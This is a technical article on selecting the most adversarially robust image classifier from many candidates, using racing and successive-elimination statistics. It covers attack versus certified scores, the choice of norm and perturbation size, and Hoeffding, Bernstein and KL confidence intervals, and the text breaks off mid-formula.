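# Selecting the most adversarially robust model by racing and successive elimination

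## The selection problem and the cost of testing every model

Adversarially robust model selection means choosing, from several trained models, the one that best keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Testing one model can take fifteen hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and there may be dozens to test. Racing and successive elimination avoid testing every model in full by running the models side by side, dropping those that fall behind, and using the remaining computation on the rest. Researchers in statistics and machine learning developed both methods for other problems, and few people have tried them on robustness.

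### Adversarial examples, attacks and verifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Take a photograph of a deer that an image classifier labels correctly. Changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can switch the label to "horse". To make this exact, let $f$ be a classifier that gives each class a score, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector $\delta$ with

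$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the adversary. Usually $\Delta$ contains every change whose size, in some norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly use ℓ∞ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The adversary may then shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They keep $\varepsilon$ small so that the correct label stays the same.

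An attack is a program that searches for such a $\delta$. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the model's error changes with each pixel value and takes a small step in the direction that raises the error. If the step leaves $\Delta$, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process. A successful search shows that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed search doesn't show that it is robust, since a stronger attack might succeed. Croce and colleagues describe one defence whose designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks run in sequence, lowered this to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of one of those four lowered it to 7.4%.

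A verifier is a program that tries to prove the opposite: that no perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ changes the model's answer on a given input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write the property as

$$\|x_0 - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x_0) = \arg\max f(x) \quad\text{for all } x_0.$$

Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of permitted inputs at once. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case the bounds allow, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time or memory runs out. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as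 networks grow. Verifiers therefore either use approximate bounds or need much more computation (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express it through $\delta^\star(x)$, the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify $x$:

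$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x)\| > \varepsilon\,\big].$$

An input that the model gets wrong has $\delta^\star = 0$ and counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can compute $\delta^\star$ for a large network, so people bound $\rho$ from above with attacks or from below with proofs.

### A grid in which every cell costs computation

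The selection problem can be represented as a grid with a row for each candidate model and a column for each test input. A cell is 1 if the candidate withstands every allowed perturbation of that input and 0 otherwise, so a candidate's robust accuracy is the average of its row. Filling a cell takes one evaluation, either an attack or a verifier call. Exhaustive evaluation fills the whole grid and selects the candidate with the highest average.

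Filling every cell would be easy if the cells recorded ordinary accuracy, because each would take a single pass of the input through the network. Measuring robustness takes far more computation. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes while running AutoAttack under ℓ∞ on 13 models, and the averages ranged from 192 to 6,691 passes per input. An appendix to *RobustBench* reports times between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per model on one Tesla V100 GPU. For ImageNet, the benchmark uses a fixed random subset of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, because its designers judged the full set infeasible. Verifiers can be slower still. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) needed 1,381 processor hours to verify 31 digit-recognition networks on only 100 inputs each.

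Much of this effort is unnecessary, because exhaustive evaluation measures every model to the same precision when selection only requires identifying the most robust one. A model that fails on most of its first 50 inputs will almost certainly not be the best, yet exhaustive evaluation still tests it on all the remaining inputs. Such models are common. Of the 27 CIFAR-10 networks that König compared, 15 had no input on which the verifier could prove them robust.

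### Eight candidates and 1,000 inputs

An invented example, used throughout, makes the waste easier to measure. Eight candidates, A to H, have true robust accuracies of 0.70, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. A candidate's true robust accuracy is its robust accuracy over the whole population of inputs it might receive. The tester does not know these values but has a random sample of 1,000 inputs from that population. Testing all eight candidates on every sampled input takes 8,000 evaluations.

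The gap between A and another candidate largely decides how many inputs it takes to tell the two apart. As a rough standard, ask when the gap reaches twice the standard error of the measured difference. If the two candidates' results are independent, that happens at

$$n = \frac{4\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{(p_A - p_i)^2}$$

inputs, where $p_A$ and $p_i$ are the two robust accuracies.

| Candidate | True robust accuracy | Gap to A | Inputs needed to tell it from A |
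|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | – | – |
| B | 0.68 | 0.02 | 4,276 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.06 | 490 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 180 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.15 | 82 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.20 | 46 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.30 | 20 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.40 | 11 |

Rejecting H is easy and separating A from B is hard. The gap enters the formula squared, so a gap 20 times smaller needs about 400 times as many inputs. Even the full set of 1,000 is too small for A and B: the expected scores are 700 and 680 successes, and chance alone would bring B level with A or ahead of it about one time in six. (Candidates tested on the same inputs tend to fail on the same hard ones, which usually makes the comparison sharper than this calculation suggests.)

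By this standard, candidates C to H together need only 829 evaluations, compared with 6,000 under exhaustive evaluation. Adding 1,000 each for A and B brings the total to 2,829 instead of 8,000. We should expect any real procedure to save somewhat less, because two standard errors is a lenient standard and the calculation uses the true values. A tester would have to estimate those values by checking the scores repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of error.

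Counting evaluations also overstates the waste a little, because attacks finish sooner on weak models. AutoAttack stops attacking an input once one of its four attacks succeeds, so only inputs that survive the first three go through all four. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ results, the number of passes per input is about 190 plus 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy. By that estimate, A would need about 6,900 passes per input and H about 3,100. Candidates C to H, which have no prospect of winning, would then take 69% of the computation in an exhaustive evaluation, although they fill 75% of the cells.

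How much does a wrong choice matter? The usual measure is regret, the robust accuracy lost by choosing the selected model instead of the best one:

$$R = \rho(\text{best}) - \rho(\text{selected}).$$

Choosing B instead of A gives a regret of 0.02, which many users would accept, while choosing H gives a regret of 0.40. König computes regret on the test inputs, so exhaustive evaluation has zero regret by definition. When regret is measured on the wider population, as in the example, exhaustive evaluation can also pick the wrong model.

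### Racing, with a fixed confidence or a fixed budget

A race fills the grid column by column instead of row by row. It tests all the candidates on the first input, or on a small first batch, compares their scores, and uses an elimination rule to drop any that have fallen too far behind. The survivors are tested on further inputs in the same way until one candidate remains or the inputs or available computation run out. In the example, a race might drop H and G within the first hundred inputs and F and E some time later, then use most of its computation on A, B and perhaps C. This saves the computation needed to test the dropped candidates on the remaining inputs. However, an unlucky run of early inputs could eliminate A. A strict rule guards against this by requiring more evidence before dropping a candidate, but it saves less computation.

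The tester also has to choose what to hold fixed. Under fixed confidence, the tester sets the permitted probability of a wrong choice, say 5%, and the procedure runs until the evidence meets that standard. The number of evaluations then depends on how close the candidates are. The race would end early if A were far ahead, but B is only 0.02 behind, so the race may use all 1,000 inputs and still leave two models. In that case, the tester should report a tie.

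Under a fixed budget, the tester sets the number of evaluations, say 2,000, and the procedure must select a model after using them. The probability of error is small when the gaps between candidates are wide and larger when they are narrow. A team that needs a defensible claim about its choice will want fixed confidence, while a team with a GPU for only a limited time has to work with a fixed budget.

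### Where the choice arises

The problem arises most directly in public model collections. RobustBench is a leaderboard of robust image classifiers with a companion library, the Model Zoo, from which a user can load a model in two lines of code. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four main rankings, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. Those 98 models average 53.44% robust accuracy, about 22 percentage points below the best, which reaches 75.28%. This gap is wide compared with those in the table above, and a race could quickly reject a model with average accuracy.

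A user whose photographs and perturbation size match the leaderboard's can choose its top-ranked model, though Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on the benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use. Many users have different data or face a different kind of adversary, so they have to test the candidates again. At ten hours per model, which is plausible given the running times above, testing 98 models would take one GPU nearly six weeks.

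The candidates may also come from a single team's training runs. Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in random seed on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, and tried to verify each one on 100 inputs. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the share of inputs verified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, so it would have been useless for telling the good networks from the bad. Racing suits candidates that differ this much, but Le and Cao object to picking the best seed at all. On a second dataset, of Martian surface images, a network's score on one half of the test inputs poorly predicted its score on the other half.

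Searching over training settings multiplies the number of candidates. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) checked the robustness of the models produced during such a search, with a limit of 48 hours for each training method on each dataset. Some methods could not finish on the larger datasets. The methods that trained quickly and performed well also tended to produce models that took long to verify, so time saved in training could be lost in testing.

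In architecture search, where a program tries out many network designs, König considers robust accuracy hardly feasible as a selection criterion because it takes so much computation. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack, using a benchmark that records both for every architecture in a search space. The two rankings agree well overall, but searches guided by accuracy under attack found more robust architectures than searches guided by ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy might therefore help to narrow a large field, but finding the winner still requires running attacks or proofs. A race reduces the computation needed for that last step, but not for training the candidates, which in architecture search can take more computation than testing them.

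## Deciding what each evaluation measures

Before a race starts, the tester has to decide what a 1 in the grid stands for by choosing a norm, a perturbation size, a set of inputs, and whether to test with attacks or proofs. The tester also needs a unit for measuring how much work each evaluation takes. Most of these choices can change which candidate wins.

### Attack scores run high and certified scores run low

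A failed attack doesn't show that an input is safe, yet the attack score counts it in the model's favour. Proofs err in the other direction, because the usual convention counts an input as not certified when the verifier runs out of time. On any fixed set of inputs, then,

$$\text{certified robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack score}.$$

These two errors can put different models first. Suppose that A withstands every allowed perturbation on exactly 700 of the 1,000 inputs in the running example, and B on 680. The tester runs an attack and a verifier on both and gets these invented results:

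| Candidate | Attack succeeds | Proof completed | Neither | Attack score | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 430 | 300 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| B | 310 | 550 | 140 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

A scores 4 points higher than B under attack but 12 points lower on certified accuracy. A is in fact better, but the tester can't tell, because A's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73 and B's anywhere from 0.55 to 0.69. Wide gaps avoid this problem. If an attack reduces H's accuracy to 0.33, H is certainly worse than A on these inputs, because 0.33 is an upper bound on H's robust accuracy and is below the 0.43 that the verifier has proved for A.

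*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports a similar case in a comparison of networks with the same architecture but different training. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ under ℓ∞, a network trained on adversarial examples withstood attacks on 72.41% of the test images, but its certified score was about zero. The best network from certified training, which optimises a network so that a verifier can prove more about it, withstood attacks on 67.69% and had proofs for 64.41%. The zero comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and is very weak evidence about whether the first network is robust. According to *RobustBench*, certified scores often understate robustness by a lot, especially when certification played no part in training, and attack scores are typically much closer to the true robustness.

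A certified score measures both how robust a network is and how easily a verifier can prove it. That is the right measure for a user who needs a guarantee, because a network that nobody can verify is no use to them, however robust it is. A user who only wants the model that is hardest to fool should normally race on attack scores.

An attack that overstates every candidate's robustness by the same amount does little harm to the ranking. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its scores were about 0.5% above the RobustBench leaderboard's, and it used the same settings for every model. But the error can vary between models. In ℓ2 tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack gave two ImageNet models 31.6% and 27.5% robust accuracy. A larger set of attacks lowered these scores to 27.4%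 and 25.6%, which cut the first model's lead from 4.1 points to 1.8.

Some models defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. All three features make it hard to find which way to change the input. Such a model could win a race only because the attack doesn't work on it, so the tester should either exclude it or write an attack specifically for it.

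Certified scores are lower bounds only if the verifier is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true. Programming errors can make a verifier unsound, and so can rounding, because computers store numbers to finite precision and the result of a calculation can depend on the order of the operations. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that common attacks miss. They then checked whether verifiers would report proofs that these counterexamples contradict, and found bugs in several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. Attacking the inputs that a verifier has certified is a sensible precaution, since a single success reveals a false proof. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because counterexamples can escape attacks, as those in *SoundnessBench*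 were built to do.

### Norm and perturbation size

A model that resists one kind of perturbation may be weak against another. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. It withstood AutoAttack on 66.5% of inputs under ℓ∞ but on only 9.1% under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Another model, trained with ℓ1 perturbations, scored 35.5% under ℓ∞ and 52.0% under ℓ1, so which of the two is more robust depends on the perturbation. The tester has to choose a norm that matches what the adversary can do. ℓ∞ suits small changes spread over the whole image, while ℓ1 or ℓ0 (which counts the changed values) suits changes concentrated in a few places. If several kinds of attack are plausible, a strict tester can count the model as robust on an input only when it withstands all of them.

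The perturbation size matters in the same way. Plotting robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ gives a robustness-perturbation curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. Two models' curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give an example with two classifiers that both label every unaltered input correctly. One is robust on every input at some size $\varepsilon$ and on none at $2\varepsilon$, while the other is robust on half the inputs at both sizes. They also prove that for any two disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier is better throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

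Their experiments show the same thing in trained networks. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ and reported error rates, which convert to these robust accuracies:

| Training method | $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
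| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network drops from first place to last. Researchers commonly use these three sizes or ones close to them. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one size.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 inputs for each, to see whether the models' robustness rankings changed with perturbation size. They ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places between two of the sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

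Ranks can make the changes look larger than they are. With 1,000 inputs, each score has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Some reordering is also unavoidable, because at very small perturbation sizes the ranking is close to the ranking by ordinary accuracy. Still, the model that wins at one size may not win at another, so the tester should choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing any scores, based on what the adversary could plausibly do. Otherwise the tester could easily settle on the size that favours a preferred model.

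### Ranking by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), a score that avoids the choice of $\varepsilon$ by covering the whole curve. It relies on minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation instead of testing one fixed size. For each model $f$ and input $x$, the attacks return a distance $d(x;f)$, the size of the smallest such perturbation they found. One set of distances is enough to draw the whole curve.

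The defence frontier is the curve of an ideal model that does as well on each input as the pool's best model for that input. The DOI is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier, so it runs from 0 to 1. Scionis and colleagues report it as a percentage.

The areas have a simple meaning. An input with distance $d$ counts as withstood at every size from 0 up to $d$, so it adds an amount proportional to $d$ to the area. The area is therefore the average distance, and the index becomes

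$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x;g)},$$

where $g$ runs over all the models in the pool. The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking by the DOI is the same as ranking by average distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) already defined robustness as the average smallest perturbation. The frontier adds a scale that shows how far a model falls short of the best results in the pool. Adding a strong new model would lower the others' indices but leave their order alone.

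An average can hide the part of the curve that the user cares about. Suppose models P and Q are tested on four inputs. In units of 1/255, P's distances are 0, 9, 9 and 10, and Q's are 0, 6, 20 and 22. Against an adversary limited to 8/255, P is robust on three inputs and Q on two. But Q has the higher average distance, 12 compared with P's 7, and therefore the higher DOI, 0.94 compared with 0.55. Q's large distances on two inputs outweigh its failure on the input at distance 6, even though the adversary cannot use perturbations that large.

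The published results contain similar cases. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, withstood AutoAttack on 66.5% of inputs at 8/255, while two models with indices near 84% reached 67.8%. On ImageNet, one model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at the benchmark's usual size of 4/255, but their indices were close, at 75.0% and 74.1%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger at small sizes or large ones, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

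A single $\varepsilon$ is the better choice for a race when the adversary's limit is known. The DOI makes more sense for comparing published models whose future users will face different adversaries. A tester who knows only that the limit falls within a range, say from 2/255 to 8/255, could compromise by measuring the area over that range alone.

### Test inputs and units of cost

The test inputs should be a random sample of what the model will meet in use, and every candidate should face the same ones. The tester also has to decide how to score an input that the model gets wrong even when it is unaltered. Robust accuracy counts that input as a failure, but the property that Le and Cao set out to verify requires only that the model's answer stay the same, even if it is wrong. The difference hardly matters on MNIST, where their networks were over 99% accurate. On the Martian surface images,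 they stopped training at 84% accuracy, so up to 16% of inputs could in principle count as robust even though the network misclassifies them.

The fixed settings should also include software versions. The RobustBench team found that changing the version of two common libraries could shift a model's ordinary accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points. They fixed the versions and published the list of images.

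Measuring the compute each evaluation uses is harder than it looks. The running example counts evaluations, which treats every cell of the grid as using the same amount. Scionis and colleagues instead count forward and backward passes, which they call queries. This count reflects the fact that attacks end sooner on weak models, and other people can reproduce it because it doesn't depend on the machine. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model described above needed 6,558 queries per input under ℓ∞ but only 1,100 under ℓ1, where attacks usually succeeded early. However, a pass through a large network takes longer than a pass through a small one, so equal numbers of queries can take very different amounts of time if the candidates differ in size.

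Verifiers don't work in simple passes through the network, so researchers usually measure their running time in seconds. Running time can vary a lot even between networks of the same size. Mao and colleagues needed about 31 hours to certify one CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and about 83 hours for another with the same architecture on the same type of machine.

A time limit also affects the score. Le and Cao gave their verifier five minutes per input because results from a verification competition showed few further successes after that point. At this limit, 100 inputs can take up to 8.3 hours for each network and perturbation size. A faster machine may complete more proofs in five minutes, so a certified score is hard to interpret without knowing the time limit and the hardware. All candidates in a race should run on the same equipment.

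For attacks, it makes sense to record queries but set the budget in GPU hours, since the team will run out of GPU hours. For proofs, seconds on a named machine can be used for both the record and the budget.

### A trained network or a training method

Finally, a team has to decide whether the candidates are trained networks or training methods. It may want to deploy one of the networks it has already trained, or to choose a training method for future use. These are different questions because retraining the same network with another random seed can change its robust accuracy.

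Le and Cao's networks, ten for each dataset, show how large the difference can be. Within each set of ten only the seed differed, and the spread depended on the perturbation size:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Mean share verified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
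| Mars images | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars images | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars images | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The largest difference between two seeds was 83 points. Le and Cao compared this difference with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were about 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that the papers' results are probably unconvincing.

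That conclusion looks too strong, because the spread depends heavily on how the networks were trained. Le and Cao used an ordinary training loss and chose perturbation sizes at which proofs were starting to fail. With certified training, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.68 points across three seeds. One of the 11 papers introduced the certified-training method SABR and reported a 7.26-point improvement. Mao and colleagues measured a spread of at most 0.62 points for SABR.

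Adversarial training seems similarly stable under attack. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five runs, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three. The attack's own randomness adds very little variation. When the RobustBench team repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, the scores had standard deviations below 0.02 points.

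A team choosing a network to deploy can benefit from variation between seeds. Some of the ten MNIST networks are far better than others, and a race could find the good ones quickly. Le and Cao object that picking the best seed treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data, and that a network that does well by luck may not keep doing well. On MNIST, though, the correlation between scores on the two halves of the test inputs was at least 0.966 at every perturbation size, while on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311.

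Sampling error could explain much of the Mars result. At $\varepsilon = 0.0006$, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points among ten equally robust networks tested on 100 inputs. The measured standard deviation was 5.9, so the networks may have differed little in robustness. The MNIST spread of 28.9 points is far larger than chance could produce. A race between the Mars networks should either use many more inputs or end in a tie. For both Mars and MNIST, any winner should be checked on inputs that were not used to select it.

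A team choosing a training method needs several networks from each method, because one network may be lucky or unlucky. Suppose that two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds and that their average robust accuracies differ by $g$. By the two-standard-error standard used earlier, and ignoring the error from testing on a limited number of inputs, telling the methods apart takes

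$$k = \frac{8\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

seeds per method. With the MNIST spread of 28.9 points, a difference of 10 points would take 67 seeds per method. With a spread of 0.7 points, one seed each would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points, although the team would need a few more to measure the spread in the first place. Extra test inputs can't make up for missing seeds, because they only make the scores of the existing networks more precise.

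## Dropping models when their confidence intervals separate

The tester needs a rule for deciding when a candidate is too far behind for bad luck to explain. In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore (1993) put a confidence interval around each candidate's average score and drop a candidate when its whole interval lies below the leader's. They developed the rule for other model-selection problems, and neither they nor the researchers who refined it tested it on adversarial robustness. The statistics still apply because each evaluation scores 0 or 1, however long the attack or proof takes. But the rule may not bring the same savings, so the figures for candidates A to H below are calculated from the invented example.

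### The Hoeffding race

The race repeats these steps until one candidate remains or the inputs run out:

1. Draw an unused input at random.
2. Test every survivor on it and update the survivors' average scores.
3. Compute an interval for each survivor, reaching a distance $w_t$ above and below its average after $t$ inputs.
4. Find the highest lower limit among the survivors, and drop every candidate whose upper limit is below it.

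Let $n$ be the number of inputs available, $m$ the number of candidates at the start, and $\Delta$ the permitted probability of error (no longer the set of perturbations). The half-width is then

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2nm/\Delta)}{2t}}.$$

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a candidate's true score is $p$ and its average over $t$ independent results is $\hat p_t$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p_t - p| > w\big) \le 2e^{-2tw^2}.$$

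That covers one interval, but a race may compute one for every candidate after every input, up to $nm$ intervals. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval fails to contain its candidate's true score is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. If each chance is at most $\Delta/(nm)$, the sum is at most $\Delta$. Setting $2e^{-2tw^2} = \Delta/(nm)$ and solving for $w$ gives the half-width.

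If every interval contains its true score, the race cannot drop the best candidate. Its upper limit is at least its true score, which is at least any rival's true score, which is at least that rival's lower limit. So with probability at least $1-\Delta$ the best candidate survives to the end, though other candidates may survive too.

In the running example, $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 8$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, so $w_t$ is about $2.52/\sqrt{t}$. Suppose that each observed score equals the true one. The race then drops a rival once its gap to A exceeds $2w_t$, which takes $25.35/\text{gap}^2$ inputs. H drops out after 159 inputs, G after 282 and F after 634. E would need 1,127 inputs, more than the 1,000 available, so A to E all survive. The race uses 159 + 282 + 634 + 5,000 = 6,075 evaluations, 24% fewer than the full 8,000.

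Observed scores fluctuate, so a real race could drop H sooner or later than this. *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) proves a limit on how late a candidate can be dropped. If every interval contains its model's true score, the candidate is eliminated by the time $w_t$ has shrunk to a quarter of its gap, which for H takes at most 634 inputs.

The rule is very cautious. To eliminate A on the last input, B would need to lead by 0.16, but it is expected to trail by 0.02. If results are independent, that lead is more than eight standard errors from the expected value. The actual chance of eliminating A is therefore far below the permitted 5%, and Maron and Moore call the bound extremely pessimistic. Most of the refinements below are meant to make the rule less cautious.

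### The original experiments

Maron and Moore raced simple predictors that differed in how many neighbouring data points they used and how they weighted them. They set $\Delta = 0.01$ and counted queries, meaning one model tested on one data point:

| Problem | Data points | Models at start | Queries, exhaustive | Queries, race | Saved | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOT | 972 | 95 | 92,340 | 15,637 | 83% | 6 |
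| ENERGY | 2,444 | 189 | 461,916 | 121,400 | 74% | 40 |
| DISCONT | 500 | 95 | 47,500 | 25,144 | 47% | 29 |
| POWER | 210 | 95 | 19,950 | 13,119 | 34% | 48 |
| PROTEIN | 4,965 | 95 | 471,675 | 349,405 | 26% | 60 |
| POOL | 259 | 95 | 24,605 | 22,095 | 10% | 75 |

In every case, the model that exhaustive evaluation would have chosen was among those left. The savings varied widely because some problems had clear winners and others didn't. ROBOT, a problem of learning to control a juggling robot arm, had a few clear winners, and the race dropped the other 89 models after an average of about 110 data points each. In POOL, a problem of predicting shots on a pool table, most of the models performed about equally well, and the 75 survivors took 88% of the race's queries.

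POOL also had only 259 data points, so the half-width never fell below 17% of the range of possible errors, and two models had to differ by about a third of that range before the race could separate them. More data helps only if the models differ, though. PROTEIN had the most data points of the six problems and saved just 26%.

Robustness leaderboards look more like ROBOT than POOL, but the plain rule is still slow on them. The average score of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted is about 22 points below the best. In a race of all 98 on 1,000 inputs with $\Delta = 0.05$, the rule would keep a model with that average score for about 640 inputs.

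### Fewer checks and tighter intervals

The easiest improvement is to check less often. The union bound makes each interval wider as the number of intervals grows, and checking after every input in the running example requires 8,000 of them. If the tester compares scores only after every 50 inputs, there are 160 intervals, and the logarithm in the half-width falls from 12.7 to 8.8. The tester then drops H after 150 inputs, G after 200, F after 450 and E after 800, for a total of 5,600 evaluations. Evaluations usually run in batches on a GPU anyway, so checking less often has no drawback. In a related procedure, Mnih and colleagues reduce the number of checks further by spacing them geometrically, so that each comes after a fixed multiple of the previous number of samples.

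Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, reduce the correction for computing many intervals in another way. They count only the intervals that the race can still compute, which excludes any further intervals for candidates it has dropped. They also keep the tightest limits found so far for each candidate. The smaller count makes little difference here because the interval width depends only on the count's logarithm, so the race would drop F about 11 inputs sooner.

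Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results and ignores how much they vary. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Mnih and colleagues put in its place, uses the observed standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$. For results between 0 and 1 and an error of $\delta$ per interval, its half-width is

$$\hat\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\log(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3\log(3/\delta)}{t}.$$

They raced 11 versions of a nearest-neighbour predictor on three datasets:

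| Dataset | Saved, Hoeffding | Left | Saved, Bernstein | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARCOS (robot arm torques) | 0.0% | 11 | 44.9% | 4 |
| Local (artificial curve) | 6.0% | 9 | 33.1% | 6 |
| Covertype2 (forest type, right or wrong) | 14.9% | 8 | 29.3% | 5 |

The improvement was smallest on Covertype2, the only dataset with 0/1 results, because such results vary as much as bounded results can. Covertype2 also had 50,000 data points, enough to make the second term of the formula negligible, which it isn't with 1,000 inputs. In the running example, the Bernstein race would drop H after 443 inputs and G after 685, keep F to the end, and use 7,128 evaluations, more than the plain Hoeffding race. Variance-based bounds are a poor choice for 0/1 results on a small test set, but they suit a race that compares models by smallest successful perturbation, where most distances may lie well inside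 the permitted range.

A better interval for 0/1 results uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a true score $q$ explains an observed score $\hat p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p, q) = \hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}.$$

The interval contains every $q$ for which $t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p, q) \le \log(2nm/\Delta)$. *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013) gives improved theoretical bounds using such intervals. The interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, but it is hardly narrower for scores near one half, so F would drop out after about 600 inputs instead of 634.

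The difference between the rules is large when scores are near 0 or 1, and certified scores are often near 0. Suppose that a verifier proves the leader robust on 10% of inputs and a second candidate robust on none, as with the 15 CIFAR-10 networks in König's comparison. With eight candidates and 1,000 inputs, the Hoeffding rule would need 2,536 inputs to drop the second candidate, the Bernstein rule 1,349, and the Kullback–Leibler rule 334. A race on certified scores should therefore use the Kullback–Leibler rule by default.

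### Successive elimination

The Hoeffding race requires $n$ in advance. A team that can keep collecting inputs may prefer successive elimination. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) designed it in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* for the multi-armed bandit problem, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Here the options are candidates, and the reward is 1 when a candidate withstands an input.

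The procedure tests every survivor once per round and drops any whose average is at least $2\alpha_t$ below the leader's, where

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(c\,m\,t^2/\Delta)}{t}}$$

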